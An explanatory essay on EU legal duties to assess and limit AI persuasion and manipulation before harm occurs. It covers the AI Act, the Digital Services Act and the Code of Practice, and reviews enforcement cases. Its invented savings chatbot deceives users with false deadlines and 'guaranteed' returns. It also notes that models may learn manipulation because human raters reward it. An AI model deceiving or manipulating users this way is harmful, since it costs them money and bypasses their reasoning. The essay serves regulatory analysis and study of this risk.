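# Legal duties to assess and limit the persuasive power of AI models before harm occurs

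## What it means to assess persuasion in advance

Consumer law has long dealt with manipulation after the event, when a court or an authority finds that a trader misled a customer and imposes a fine or orders compensation. Since 2022 the European Union has also required some companies to assess beforehand whether an online service or an AI model could manipulate people on a large scale, and to reduce that risk. The main texts are the Digital Services Act of 2022, which covers online platforms and search engines, the AI Act of 2024, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with part of the AI Act. A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products.

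An ex ante duty is a legal duty to assess or reduce a risk before harm occurs, whereas authorities enforce an ex post prohibition after someone has committed the forbidden act.

### An invented case

Suppose a company releases a savings chatbot in March. The company earns a commission on one investment fund and has instructed the chatbot to recommend it. Over the summer, 40,000 people move money into the fund after long conversations with the chatbot. In many of these conversations, the chatbot describes the returns as guaranteed or falsely warns that the offer closes within the hour. In November the fund collapses, and the average user loses €2,000.

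Under an ex post prohibition, the company's legal trouble begins with the complaints. An authority obtains the chat logs and examines whether the chatbot used a forbidden technique and whether that technique changed what people decided. It may also have to assess harm, because the AI Act's ban on manipulation applies only where significant harm has followed or is reasonably likely. Significant harm includes financial harm, according to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox. The company may then have to pay a fine, compensate users or withdraw the product. It had good reason to be careful before November, but the ban did not require it to run any test or write any document.

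Under an ex ante duty, the company must work out before March what a chatbot with a sales target could do to people with savings, test it, decide whether the result is acceptable, change the product if it is not, and keep a record that a regulator can read. Releasing the chatbot untested would break this duty even if no user lost money. If the company did all the work properly and people were still harmed, it would have met the duty but might still face a claim under the ban.

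### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

To test for manipulation, a company first needs to know what counts as manipulation. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, sort the forms of influence in roughly this way:

- Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does, provided that the person could in principle resist it.
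- Rational persuasion is persuasion by relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. The chatbot sets out the fund's fees and its ten-year record, and the user makes up her mind.
- Manipulation is persuasion that works by getting around or weakening a person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. The false deadline is an example.
- Deception is the kind of manipulation that plants a false belief, such as the belief that the returns are guaranteed.
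- Coercion lies outside persuasion, because it leaves the person no real choice. A chatbot that threatened to publish a user's private messages unless he invested would be coercing him.

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice. They describe a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and also shames the client about his body. The savings chatbot could likewise follow an accurate table of fees with an invented deadline. On their account, even a sound argument does not count as rational persuasion if it is made in technical language that the listener cannot understand.

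Philosophers have not agreed on a definition either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) groups most accounts into three families. The first holds that manipulation bypasses or undermines reason, often because the target does not notice the influence. This fits subliminal advertising better than nagging or guilt trips, which happen in plain sight. The second treats manipulation as trickery, which covers gaslighting but does not easily explain nagging. The third treats it as pressure short of coercion, though most of its supporters claim only that some manipulation takes this form.

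The disagreement affects how tests are designed. A tester who counts false statements will catch the promise of guaranteed returns but may miss a chatbot that raises the same fund eleven times in one conversation. Framing is even harder to test. The encyclopedia describes a surgeon who tells a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate, and reports no consensus on when such wording is manipulative. The statement "The fund gained in nine of the last ten years" raises the same problem.

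*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems (2023)* notes that defining manipulation by intent requires measuring an AI system's intent, but leaving intent out may make the definition too broad. An ex ante duty eases this problem somewhat, because a provider can look for manipulative techniques and effects without first deciding whether the model has intent.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

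Manipulation can do harm in two ways. Process harm lies in the influence itself. On many accounts, the chatbot injures the user's autonomy by bypassing her reasoning, even if she loses no money. Outcome harm, such as the lost €2,000, follows from the changed belief or decision.

Process harm and outcome harm can occur separately. If a chatbot used a false deadline to push someone into a sound pension plan, there would be process harm but perhaps no outcome harm. If it argued honestly for a fund that later collapsed, there would be outcome harm without process harm. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a person who gives a child a nutritious meal for good reasons, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

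They argue that developers have concentrated on outcomes and should pay more attention to the process. Outcomes depend heavily on the person. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. People also agree more widely that manipulative methods are wrong than they do about which results are bad. Finally, before release, a tester can reliably observe what a model does, but the real-world outcomes do not yet exist. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, also makes this last point.

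A provider also has to estimate how much people stand to lose and how many people are at risk, because examining the process of persuasion is not enough to decide which cases deserve more effort. A false deadline is the same technique whether it pressures someone to buy a box of tea or to commit their life savings.

### Capability, propensity and efficacy

"How persuasive is this model?" can mean several things, and a test that answers one reading may leave the others open.

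Persuasive capability is how far a model can change people's beliefs or behaviour when someone tries to make it do so. To measure it for the savings chatbot, testers would tell the underlying model to sell the fund as hard as it could, then measure how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations (2025)* cites a similar philosophical definition, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". It also separates competence from performance. A model may be able to persuade people even if it does badly in a test that makes little effort to draw out that ability.

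Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative techniques under given conditions. To measure it, the testers would give the chatbot its ordinary instructions and calculate the share of replies that contain a technique such as a false deadline. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capabilities, which are what a system can do, from propensities, which are what it tends to do.

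Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change after using the model, compared with a group who didn't use it. If users of the chatbot put 60% of a test budget into the fund and people who read a neutral factsheet put in 45%, the 15-percentage-point difference is a measure of efficacy.

A system can be high on one of the three and low on another. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate, and is therefore less likely to succeed at persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues found that propensity to manipulate did not consistently predict efficacy.

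The European Commission's Code lists "capabilities to manipulate, persuade, or deceive" as one possible source of risk and a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways as another. Both are worth assessing, because high capability does not show that a model misleads anyone in ordinary use, and a low tendency toward harmful use under the developer's own settings is limited reassurance if a customer with a financial motive can rewrite the instructions.

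It is also not obvious that a provider should push every persuasive tendency towards zero. In Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' model, success at a task rises steadily with capability but is highest within a middle band of a propensity, and too much or too little of that propensity leads to failure. Their example is risk aversion, where recklessness and paralysis both lead to poor choices. Similarly, a savings chatbot that never pressed a point might fail to talk a user out of an obvious fraud.

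### Reading an effect in points

Experiments usually express efficacy in points on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement with a statement) to 100 (complete agreement). Participants first rate their agreement with the statement. Some then talk to a model that tries to persuade them, while a control group does not. Everyone then rates the statement again. The effect is the average final rating of those who talked to the model minus the average final rating of the control group. If these averages are 62 and 50, the effect is 12 points.

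Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used this method with UK adults on political issues. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.76 points. The control group is needed because people's answers can shift between two ratings for reasons unrelated to the model, such as second thoughts or news they have just heard.

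An average shift of 12 points could mean that everyone moved by 12 points, or that a quarter of the participants moved by 48 and the rest did not move. These are very different results for a provider worried about vulnerable users. An effect can also sound much larger as a relative percentage than in points, even though both figures are correct. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points more than a 200-word written message did, which they also express as 41% more persuasive.

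The measured effect also depends on the control group. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue (2026)* found that frontier AI systems changed political attitudes more than expert human persuaders did. Its control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic. If the control group had read a good campaign leaflet instead, the same models would probably have shown a smaller effect. A legal threshold of "10 points" would therefore mean little unless the law also specified what the control group sees.

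Time is another variable. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

Attitudes also do not reliably predict actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions (2026)* reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, but that effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated. The savings chatbot's provider could therefore measure a small change in users' opinion of the fund and wrongly conclude that few would buy it.

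Finally, the number includes persuasion of every kind, so an honest chatbot with excellent evidence might also score 12 points. Evaluators would have to examine the conversations to find out how much of the effect came from manipulation.

### The parts of an ex ante duty

A law can require a provider to do any or all of the following, and the savings chatbot shows what each would involve.

1. Identify the risk. The company writes down how the chatbot could lead people into bad investments, and which people.
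2. Measure it. The company tests capability, propensity or efficacy, or some mixture.
3. Decide. Someone with authority compares the results with a standard and concludes that the risk is or is not acceptable.
4. Mitigate. The company removes the sales target, trains the model differently, adds a warning or delays the release.
5. Report. A regulator, and possibly the public, receives an account of the tests and the decision.
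6. Submit to audit. An outsider checks whether the company did what it reported, and whether the work was any good.

The Code of Practice combines most of these. Its signatories commit to completing a full round of assessment and mitigation at least before they place a model on the market, and to reporting to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. If they find a risk unacceptable, they must apply safeguards and assess it again. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that this process repeats until every identified risk is acceptable.

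A duty to assess differs from a duty to limit. In the Code's glossary, "systemic risk assessment" covers identifying a risk, analysing it and deciding whether it is acceptable, while "mitigations" is a separate heading. A company with only a duty to assess could find that its chatbot moves people by 12 points through false deadlines, report this accurately, and release the product unchanged. A duty to limit might be a flat rule, such as a ban on tailoring sales messages to a customer's health records, which the company could obey without measuring anything.

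When a law links the duty to assess persuasion to the duty to limit it, the effect depends largely on who sets the standard at the third step. Under the Code, signatories define the criteria for acceptable risk in their own safety frameworks. A signatory therefore has to limit a model's persuasive power only when its own criteria require it, provided those criteria are adequate.

### Which companies have the duty

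In practice, three companies may be behind the savings chatbot, rather than the one assumed so far. One develops the general-purpose model, another builds the chatbot and offers it as a service, and a third, perhaps a bank, makes it available to its customers. Lawyers usually call the first a model provider, the second a service or system provider, and the third a deployer.

The duties fall on them unevenly. The AI Act's ban can apply to all three because it covers using an AI system as well as placing it on the market, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains. The ex ante duties are narrower. The Digital Services Act's duties on large-scale risk apply to very large online platforms and search engines, which the Commission designates because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act's corresponding duties apply to providers of the most capable general-purpose models. The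 independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed this meant only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

A small firm that built the savings chatbot on someone else's model would therefore fall outside both sets of duties, although it might be the only one that knew about the commission. The model's developer would have to assess the risk of manipulation without knowing about this fund. The Code partly addresses this problem in a recital, under which the assessment should cover the other software into which companies may integrate the model, as far as is reasonably foreseeable.

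## Bans on manipulative acts and the cases they miss

The EU bans manipulation in three main laws, which date from 2005, 2022 and 2024. The savings chatbot would probably break two of them.

### Misleading consumers: the 2005 Directive

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits businesses from misleading consumers or putting aggressive pressure on them. A practice is unlawful if it is likely to lead the average consumer to make a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have made. The average consumer is a legal standard, defined as a person who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. An authority does not have to show that any actual customer changed their mind. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (February 2025) use case law on the directive to interpret the newest ban, the AI Act's prohibition of manipulative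 AI. They cite a ruling of the Court of Justice of the EU that even accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's decision.

An annex to the Directive bans some practices outright, including falsely claiming that an offer will end very soon in order to rush the customer, as the savings chatbot did. The company would be in breach even if no user had lost money.

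The Directive covers only dealings between businesses and consumers, so it is of little use against a chatbot that talks someone out of voting or into a dangerous diet when nobody is selling anything.

### Deceptive interfaces: Article 25 of the Digital Services Act

Article 25 prohibits online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to choose freely. Such designs are known as dark patterns, and a common example is a subscription that is much harder to cancel than to start. The article does not apply to practices already covered by the 2005 Directive or the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

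On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the Act. Part of the case concerned the blue checkmark, because anyone could pay for "verified" status without any meaningful check by X (SCL, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, 2025). The Commission concluded that this deceived users and left them more exposed to scams and impersonation (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, 2026). Only €45 million of the fine was for the checkmark, and the other €75 million was for an inadequate advertising archive and for failing to give researchers access to data (EU Law Radar, *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)*).

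The investigation took almost two years, even though the checkmark was public and worked the same way for everyone. A chatbot writes something different for each person, in private, so an authority has no single design to examine. Article 25 also may not cover chatbots. Goutbeek (2026) observes in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a European Policy Centre paper, that a standalone chatbot does not fit comfortably into the Act's definition of a service that stores users' information and spreads it to the public.

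### Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, element by element

The AI Act's ban on manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers all AI systems, whenever they came onto the market, as the European Commission confirms in its FAQ. It protects everyone, whether or not they are buying something, but its conditions are stricter than those in consumer law, and all of them must be met. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission cites their size as one reason to interpret the ban narrowly.

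The ban applies only if the system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. Subliminal techniques, such as flashing an image too quickly for people to notice, work outside conscious awareness. Manipulative techniques typically exploit a bias or psychological weakness, and people may be unable to resist them even when they notice them. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The European Commission would generally not count a chatbot's accidental factual errors as deceptive if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

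The technique must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, and a likely distortion is enough. The Commission's original proposal covered only systems meant to change behaviour, and legislators added "effect" later, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. As in consumer law, authorities normally consider how an average member of the affected group would react, but they may consider a particular individual if the system tailors its messages to each user.

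The distortion must also appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, causing her to make a decision she would not otherwise have made. In the Commission's view, an informed decision requires understanding the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's behaviour. Lawful persuasion does not impair the ability to make such a decision. It can appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it is open about its aims and gives accurate information the user can weigh for herself.

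Finally, the changed behaviour must cause significant harm to someone or be reasonably likely to do so. The harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Authorities consider how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it can be reversed. They also need a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum treats this link as a further condition and considers the overall threshold high.

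The table applies these elements to the savings chatbot and to an example from the Commission's guidelines, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking.

| Element | Savings chatbot | Stop-smoking chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Deceptive: false deadlines and "guaranteed" returns | Subliminal |
| Distorted behaviour | Users move savings that they would have left alone | Users give up a habit |
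| Impaired decision | Users do not know that the returns are uncertain | Arguable, because the technique works outside awareness |
| Significant harm | An average loss of €2,000, and far more for some | Temporary discomfort, which better health outweighs |
| Result | Probably caught | Not caught |

The stop-smoking chatbot falls outside the ban because it does no significant harm, even though it uses a technique that the ban names. It is uncertain whether the ban covers the savings chatbot, because a loss of €2,000 may be trivial for one investor and ruinous for another. An authority would have to find out who the 40,000 users were. If the company had used the same false deadline to sell overpriced tea, it would probably comply with Article 5 but still break the 2005 Directive, which does not require significant harm.

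Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like Article 5(1)(a), it requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but authorities do not have to show that the system appreciably impaired an informed decision. It would be the natural provision to use if the savings chatbot had targeted older people with failing memories. Loneliness does not count as a social or economic situation, so Article 5 would prohibit an app that exploits users' loneliness only if the app met the conditions of Article 5(1)(a).

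### What the ban leaves open for a general-purpose model

These conditions are easiest to apply to a product with one purpose and identifiable victims. A general-purpose model may hold millions of different conversations, and nobody writes its replies in advance.

One difficulty is harm that is large in total but small for each person. Suppose a shopping assistant uses minor deceptions that lead 10 million people to overspend by €4 each. Together they lose €40 million, half of what the savings chatbot's users lost, but nobody suffers significant harm. The European Commission considers the number of people affected, but it also requires a material and significant effect on individuals in each case. The 2005 Directive could still apply to the shopping assistant, but it would not apply if the same small deceptions shifted political opinions. Goutbeek points out that being persuaded to vote for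 another party is not in itself harmful. He is more worried about the power that such influence gives the few companies that control the models. The guidelines mention broader societal harm, but mainly as something that can add to individual harm.

Victims may also fail to notice the influence, in which case they have no reason to complain. Anyone else can still complain to an authority, and authorities can act on their own initiative. But even a suspicious user cannot tell from her chat log whether she would have decided differently. Suppose 60 out of 100 people buy the fund after talking to the chatbot, and 45 out of 100 buy it after reading a neutral factsheet. If the chatbot put nobody off, it accounts for 15 of the 60 purchases. The other 45 people would have bought the fund anyway, and their conversations may look the same. An authority could use this comparison to argue that the chatbot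 was likely to distort decisions, but somebody would have to run the experiment first.

A model can also manipulate people without being designed to. It may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data, or learn in training that they earn better ratings from human reviewers. The European Commission considers such a system covered by the ban even if no human intended the manipulation. Goutbeek, however, argues that authorities would have to demonstrate intent to prove "purposeful" manipulation, which is difficult when the behaviour emerged from training. The Commission's reading fits the words "or the effect" better, but its guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) acknowledges. The guidelines also exempt incidental manipulation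 if the provider took appropriate precautions against likely significant harm.

Finally, proof usually emerges only after release. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, and the Commission accepts that developers may experiment with manipulative techniques during that time. After release, most of the evidence is in private conversations that the company can access but the authority cannot. Goutbeek notes that some harmful replies may appear only after months of use, or only in some of the EU's 24 official languages.

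The ban also applies to AI systems, and a model becomes a system only when someone adds components such as a user interface. The ban clearly covers a developer that runs its own chatbot, but it is less clear whether it covers a developer that only supplies a model to other companies.

### Whether the ban already makes providers take precautions

A good reply to these objections is that Article 5 covers harm that is reasonably likely as well as harm that has happened, so a sensible provider will look for problems before release. The European Commission expects providers to build in feasible and proportionate safeguards against prohibited behaviour they can reasonably foresee. It gives the example of a well-being chatbot that leads some users to exercise excessively without rest or water. Even though the provider meant well, the chatbot falls under the ban if it is capable of distorting behaviour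 in such a harmful way and the provider has taken no appropriate preventive measures. A provider also cannot protect itself by refusing to test, because authorities will ask what it could reasonably have foreseen.

On this reading, the ban comes close to a duty to act before harm occurs. But it sets no level of acceptable risk, so a provider that takes precautions may not learn whether they were good enough until an investigation.

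The threat of a fine also has to be credible. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the enforcement rules apply from 2 August 2026, eighteen months after the bans took effect. In May 2026, member states were still designating the responsible authorities.

### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell asked when the prospect of paying damages would make a company careful enough, and when the state should set safety rules beforehand. His answer depends on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

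The savings chatbot's users lost €80 million in total. Suppose the chance of such a loss was 10%, and the company could have cut it to 2% by spending €3 million on testing and redesign. This would have reduced the expected loss by 8% of €80 million, or €6.4 million. The spending would therefore have been worthwhile, and a company that expected to pay for all the harm would have made it.

If the company has only €10 million, it cannot lose more than that, so the precautions are worth just €800,000 to it and it will not take them. A higher fine would make no difference, because the company could not pay that either. Large AI developers can afford to compensate many consumers, but small firms that build products on their models often cannot. Some harms, such as a manipulated election, are hard to compensate with any amount of money.

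Alternatively, suppose the company can pay but sees only a one-in-four chance that its victims will sue and win. The precautions are then worth €1.6 million to it, which is again less than they cost. Shavell argued that companies are likely to avoid being sued when harm is spread over many victims, takes a long time to appear or is hard to trace to its cause. Harm from AI persuasion can have all of these features, which is probably the best reason in his framework for regulating such persuasion in advance. Collective lawsuits can combine small claims, but only after someone has discovered the influence.

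Who knows more is a more evenly balanced question. Shavell favoured liability where companies understand the risks and the cost of reducing them better than a regulator, because the regulator might demand the wrong precautions. AI developers have the models, the conversation data and the engineers. But a developer that has run no experiments doesn't know how persuasive its model is either, and it may not know how its customers will use it. A duty to assess suits this situation better than a detailed technical rule, because it requires the developer to find out and can still let it choose the precautions.

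Liability is generally cheaper to administer than duties that apply before harm occurs. Courts deal only with cases in which something has gone wrong, whereas regulators and companies must spend money on harmless products too. Persuasion experiments need human participants, and a regulator needs staff who can judge the results. These costs are a reason to limit such duties to the largest services and the most capable models.

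Shavell concluded that using liability and regulation together is often best. His comparison does not fit Article 5 exactly, because he was writing about lawsuits by victims, whereas a public authority can enforce Article 5 without waiting for a victim to come forward. This makes it harder for a company to escape enforcement, but only if the authority can find out what the chatbot has been telling people.

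### The Commission's review of May 2026

The AI Act requires the European Commission to consider every year whether the list of bans in Article 5 needs changing. The Commission completed its first review on 20 May 2026. To justify a new ban, it looks for a practice that undermines EU values or fundamental rights, that Article 5 does not cover, and that other EU laws do not adequately address.

Most of the member states the Commission consulted saw no need for changes at this stage. Slightly more than 10% of the 547 responses to a public consultation proposed additional bans. The Commission also sorted 3,791 incidents that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had recorded in its database between January 2024 and May 2025.

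It identified one potential gap concerning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Article 5(1)(a) and (b) do not cover these systems because the systems do not manipulate the victims into doing anything.

The Commission proposed no new ban on manipulation. In its view, Article 5 already covers the most harmful dark patterns and addictive designs, and the 2005 Directive and the Digital Services Act may cover others. AI-assisted scams can fall under Article 5 if the financial harm is significant, and the Commission wants to see how member states interpret that condition. It decided to keep monitoring AI companions and mental-health chatbots. A proposal to ban AI-generated personas for political messaging did not appear to meet its threshold.

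The evidence was better suited to finding visible harm than gradual influence. The database relies mostly on media reports, and the Commission set aside incidents that were only hypothetical. If a chatbot slightly changed the opinions of a million people and nobody noticed, the change would probably not appear in the data. The Commission acknowledged that the databases were incomplete and that it could evaluate the bans properly only after they had applied for at least a year. Its next review is due in 2026.

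### The planned Digital Fairness Act

The Commission is also planning a Digital Fairness Act to tackle deceptive and addictive design and personalised practices that exploit people's vulnerabilities. In a 2024 "Fitness Check" of consumer law, it found that existing rules were not clear or effective enough against dark patterns and addictive design. Goutbeek reports the Commission's estimate that illegal commercial practices online cost EU consumers at least €7.9 billion a year. Writing in April 2026, he expected the Commission to propose the Act in the third or fourth quarter of that year. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on the proposal before it could become law and bind companies.

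Besides bans, Goutbeek would like the Act to restrict advertising on AI products that people use for emotional support and to give the providers of these products a duty of care. He also wants an independent testing body modelled on Euro NCAP, which crash-tests cars and publishes star ratings. The body would test, for example, whether a chatbot's safeguards weaken over a long conversation or whether it tries to make users feel guilty for leaving. Authorities could use the findings to enforce the existing bans.

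## The Digital Services Act: risk assessment by large services since 2022

Besides banning deceptive interfaces, the Digital Services Act requires the largest online services to look for and reduce large-scale risks in their products. These duties took effect for the first services in August 2023, and companies have since filed several rounds of assessments. Lawmakers had social networks, marketplaces and search engines in mind, but the European Commission first applied the duties to a chatbot, ChatGPT, in August 2026.

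### The yearly cycle

The cycle starts when the Commission designates a service. In the final text of the Act from the Council of the European Union, the threshold is an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, or roughly a tenth of the population. The company then has four months to prepare. After that it must:

1. Assess the risks (Article 34). The company identifies and analyses the systemic risks that come from the design, operation or use of its service. It does this every year, and also before it launches any function that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. It keeps the supporting documents for at least three years.
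2. Reduce them (Article 35). The company takes measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective. It might redesign an interface, add age checks, change how it shows advertisements, or test and adjust its recommender system, which is the software that chooses what each user sees.
3. Undergo an audit (Article 37). Every year an outside organisation examines whether the company has met its obligations. If the auditor's opinion is not "positive", the company has one month to set out what it will change, or to justify ignoring the auditor's recommendations.
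4. Publish the results (Article 42). The company sends the assessment, the list of measures and the audit report to the Commission as soon as they are complete. It publishes them within three months of receiving the audit report. It may cut confidential passages from the public version, but the Commission receives the full text.
5. Open its data (Article 40). Regulators can ask the company to explain how its algorithms work and how it tested them. Researchers whom a national regulator has vetted can obtain internal data, and a wider group of researchers can collect whatever is public on the service.

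A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The companies also pay a yearly fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income to fund their supervision.

Companies publish each risk assessment after the audit, so the public sees it long after it was written. The Commission designated the first services in April 2023, but they did not publish their assessments until November 2024.

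The Act requires large services both to assess risks and to limit them. A company chooses its own measures under Article 35 but, unlike a signatory of the Code of Practice, does not set the standard they must meet. The Commission can find the measures ineffective and fine the company.

### Where manipulation comes in

Article 34 lists four groups of risk that companies must consider: illegal content; negative effects on fundamental rights, including consumer protection; negative effects on elections, civic discourse and public security; and gender-based violence and harm to public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

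The word "manipulation" appears in the article only once, in a requirement to analyse how "intentional manipulation" of the service, for instance through bots or fake accounts, influences these risks. This refers to people who misuse a platform. A separate list of factors that companies must consider, such as their recommender systems, advertising systems and use of data, covers a platform's own influence on its users. If a feed shows a sad teenager more and more videos about sadness, the company must treat this as a possible risk to mental well-being, even if every account involved is genuine.

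Article 34 requires a company to carry out a diligent examination specific to its own service, but it does not expressly require an experiment. The company could conduct that examination without measuring how much the service changes what people believe or do.

Disinformation is the most familiar risk, but its place in the Act is a matter of interpretation. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* points out that Articles 34 and 35 do not mention it. Disinformation campaigns appear only in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, as examples of what companies should consider. Expert communities came to regard disinformation as a key systemic risk through years of research and discussion.

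Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, review the wider criticism that the Act never defines systemic risk. The Act's open-ended list of risks is flexible, but it leaves the term's meaning open to political pressure and negotiation with the companies. They also describe a "convergence problem", identified by other scholars, in which experts from different disciplines can model the same risk in ways that are each legitimate but incompatible. To find out whether a feed polarises voters, a computer scientist might count how often it recommends partisan accounts, while a social scientist might survey users' attitudes before and after an election. If the results conflict, the Act offers no method for choosing between them. Hacker and colleagues still consider the Digital Services Act better than the AI Act at identifying systemic risks.

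### What the published assessments contain

*From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by the civil society organisations Liberties and EPD, compares the risk assessments published in November 2024 with those published a year later, focusing on elections and civic discourse. It covers Facebook, Instagram, Google Search, YouTube, TikTok and X in both rounds, and LinkedIn only in the second.

In the first round of risk assessments, most companies focused on people who break the platform's rules and treated disinformation as the main risk to elections. They largely overlooked political advertising, influencers, polarisation and the mistaken removal of political content, and described their recommender systems only in general terms. Liberties and EPD found no substantive progress in the second round. Companies still blamed "bad actors" for most risks and rarely examined whether their own ranking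 methods or financial incentives were the cause.

LinkedIn considered whether its design might worsen harm, but largely concluded that its professional focus reduced the risk. TikTok acknowledged that its service could amplify content rapidly, but disclosed no negative findings. Meta filed almost identical reports for Facebook and Instagram, even though influencers and young users play a larger part on Instagram. Meta, Google and LinkedIn scored no higher than "limited", the midpoint of a five-point scale from "very weak" to "very strong", on any of four benchmarks. Meta scored "very weak" on whether an outsider could verify that its measures worked.

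Liberties and EPD found long lists of measures in the reports, but neither starting figures nor comparisons with similar users unaffected by the measure. Without these, a measure's effect is difficult to verify. Suppose a social network adds a warning to investment advertisements, and the share of users who click on them falls from 4% to 3%. If the share also fell from 4% to 3.1% among similar users who did not see the warning, the warning accounts for only 0.1 percentage points of the fall.

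The two organisations set their own benchmarks and want platforms to redesign their services. They also read only the public versions, and the companies may have sent the Commission figures that those versions leave out. If so, the Commission knows more than the reports suggest, but publication does little to help anyone else check the companies' work.

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that X's assessments of risks to well-being interpreted the protection of minors narrowly, concentrating on age checks and whether children could access the platform. In one report, X classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk, on the grounds that its controls were managing it.

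The Act also requires national regulators, meeting as the European Board for Digital Services, to publish a yearly overview with the Commission. The first, published in November 2025, did not give companies much of a standard to meet. Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms* reported that the regulators considered the platforms' risk management generally effective. Liberties and EPD note, however, that the overview expressly does not assess whether companies complied or offer guidance on how to comply. A critical study, *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), calls the overview largely a descriptive compilation.

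The European Board for Digital Services published a second overview, *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026), in July 2026. EFCSN, a network of European fact-checkers that had contributed evidence, welcomed the report's treatment of disinformation as a recurring risk to elections and public health. Its response, *Elections, health, scams* (2026), urges platforms to act on a risk they now recognise.

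### Assessing before launch: TikTok Lite and Grok

The requirement to assess a critical new function before deploying it is the part of Article 34 that most resembles a pre-release test. Two cases show how the Commission has used this requirement.

In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a second app, in France and Spain. Users could earn points by watching and liking videos, following creators and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The Commission suspected that this would encourage addictive use, especially among children, and asked TikTok for the risk assessment it should have completed before the launch, but TikTok did not provide it by the deadline. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards programme, and two days later TikTok suspended it voluntarily. In August the company promised to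 withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to replace it with a similar one. The Commission made these promises legally binding and closed the case without deciding whether TikTok had broken the law.

The proceedings over Grok have taken longer. The provider of X has deployed Grok, its chatbot, on the social network since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). Users can ask it to generate text and images or to add context to a post. In late 2025 and early 2026 they could also ask it to alter photographs of real people, and some used it to digitally undress children. Vergnolle cites a figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images.

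The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January 2026. According to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), a main question is whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok, including risks to users' mental well-being. The other is whether X separately assessed Grok's functions before deployment and sent that assessment to the Commission. If the suspicions prove correct, X will have breached Articles 34, 35 and 42, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*. The investigation was still open in early December 2026.

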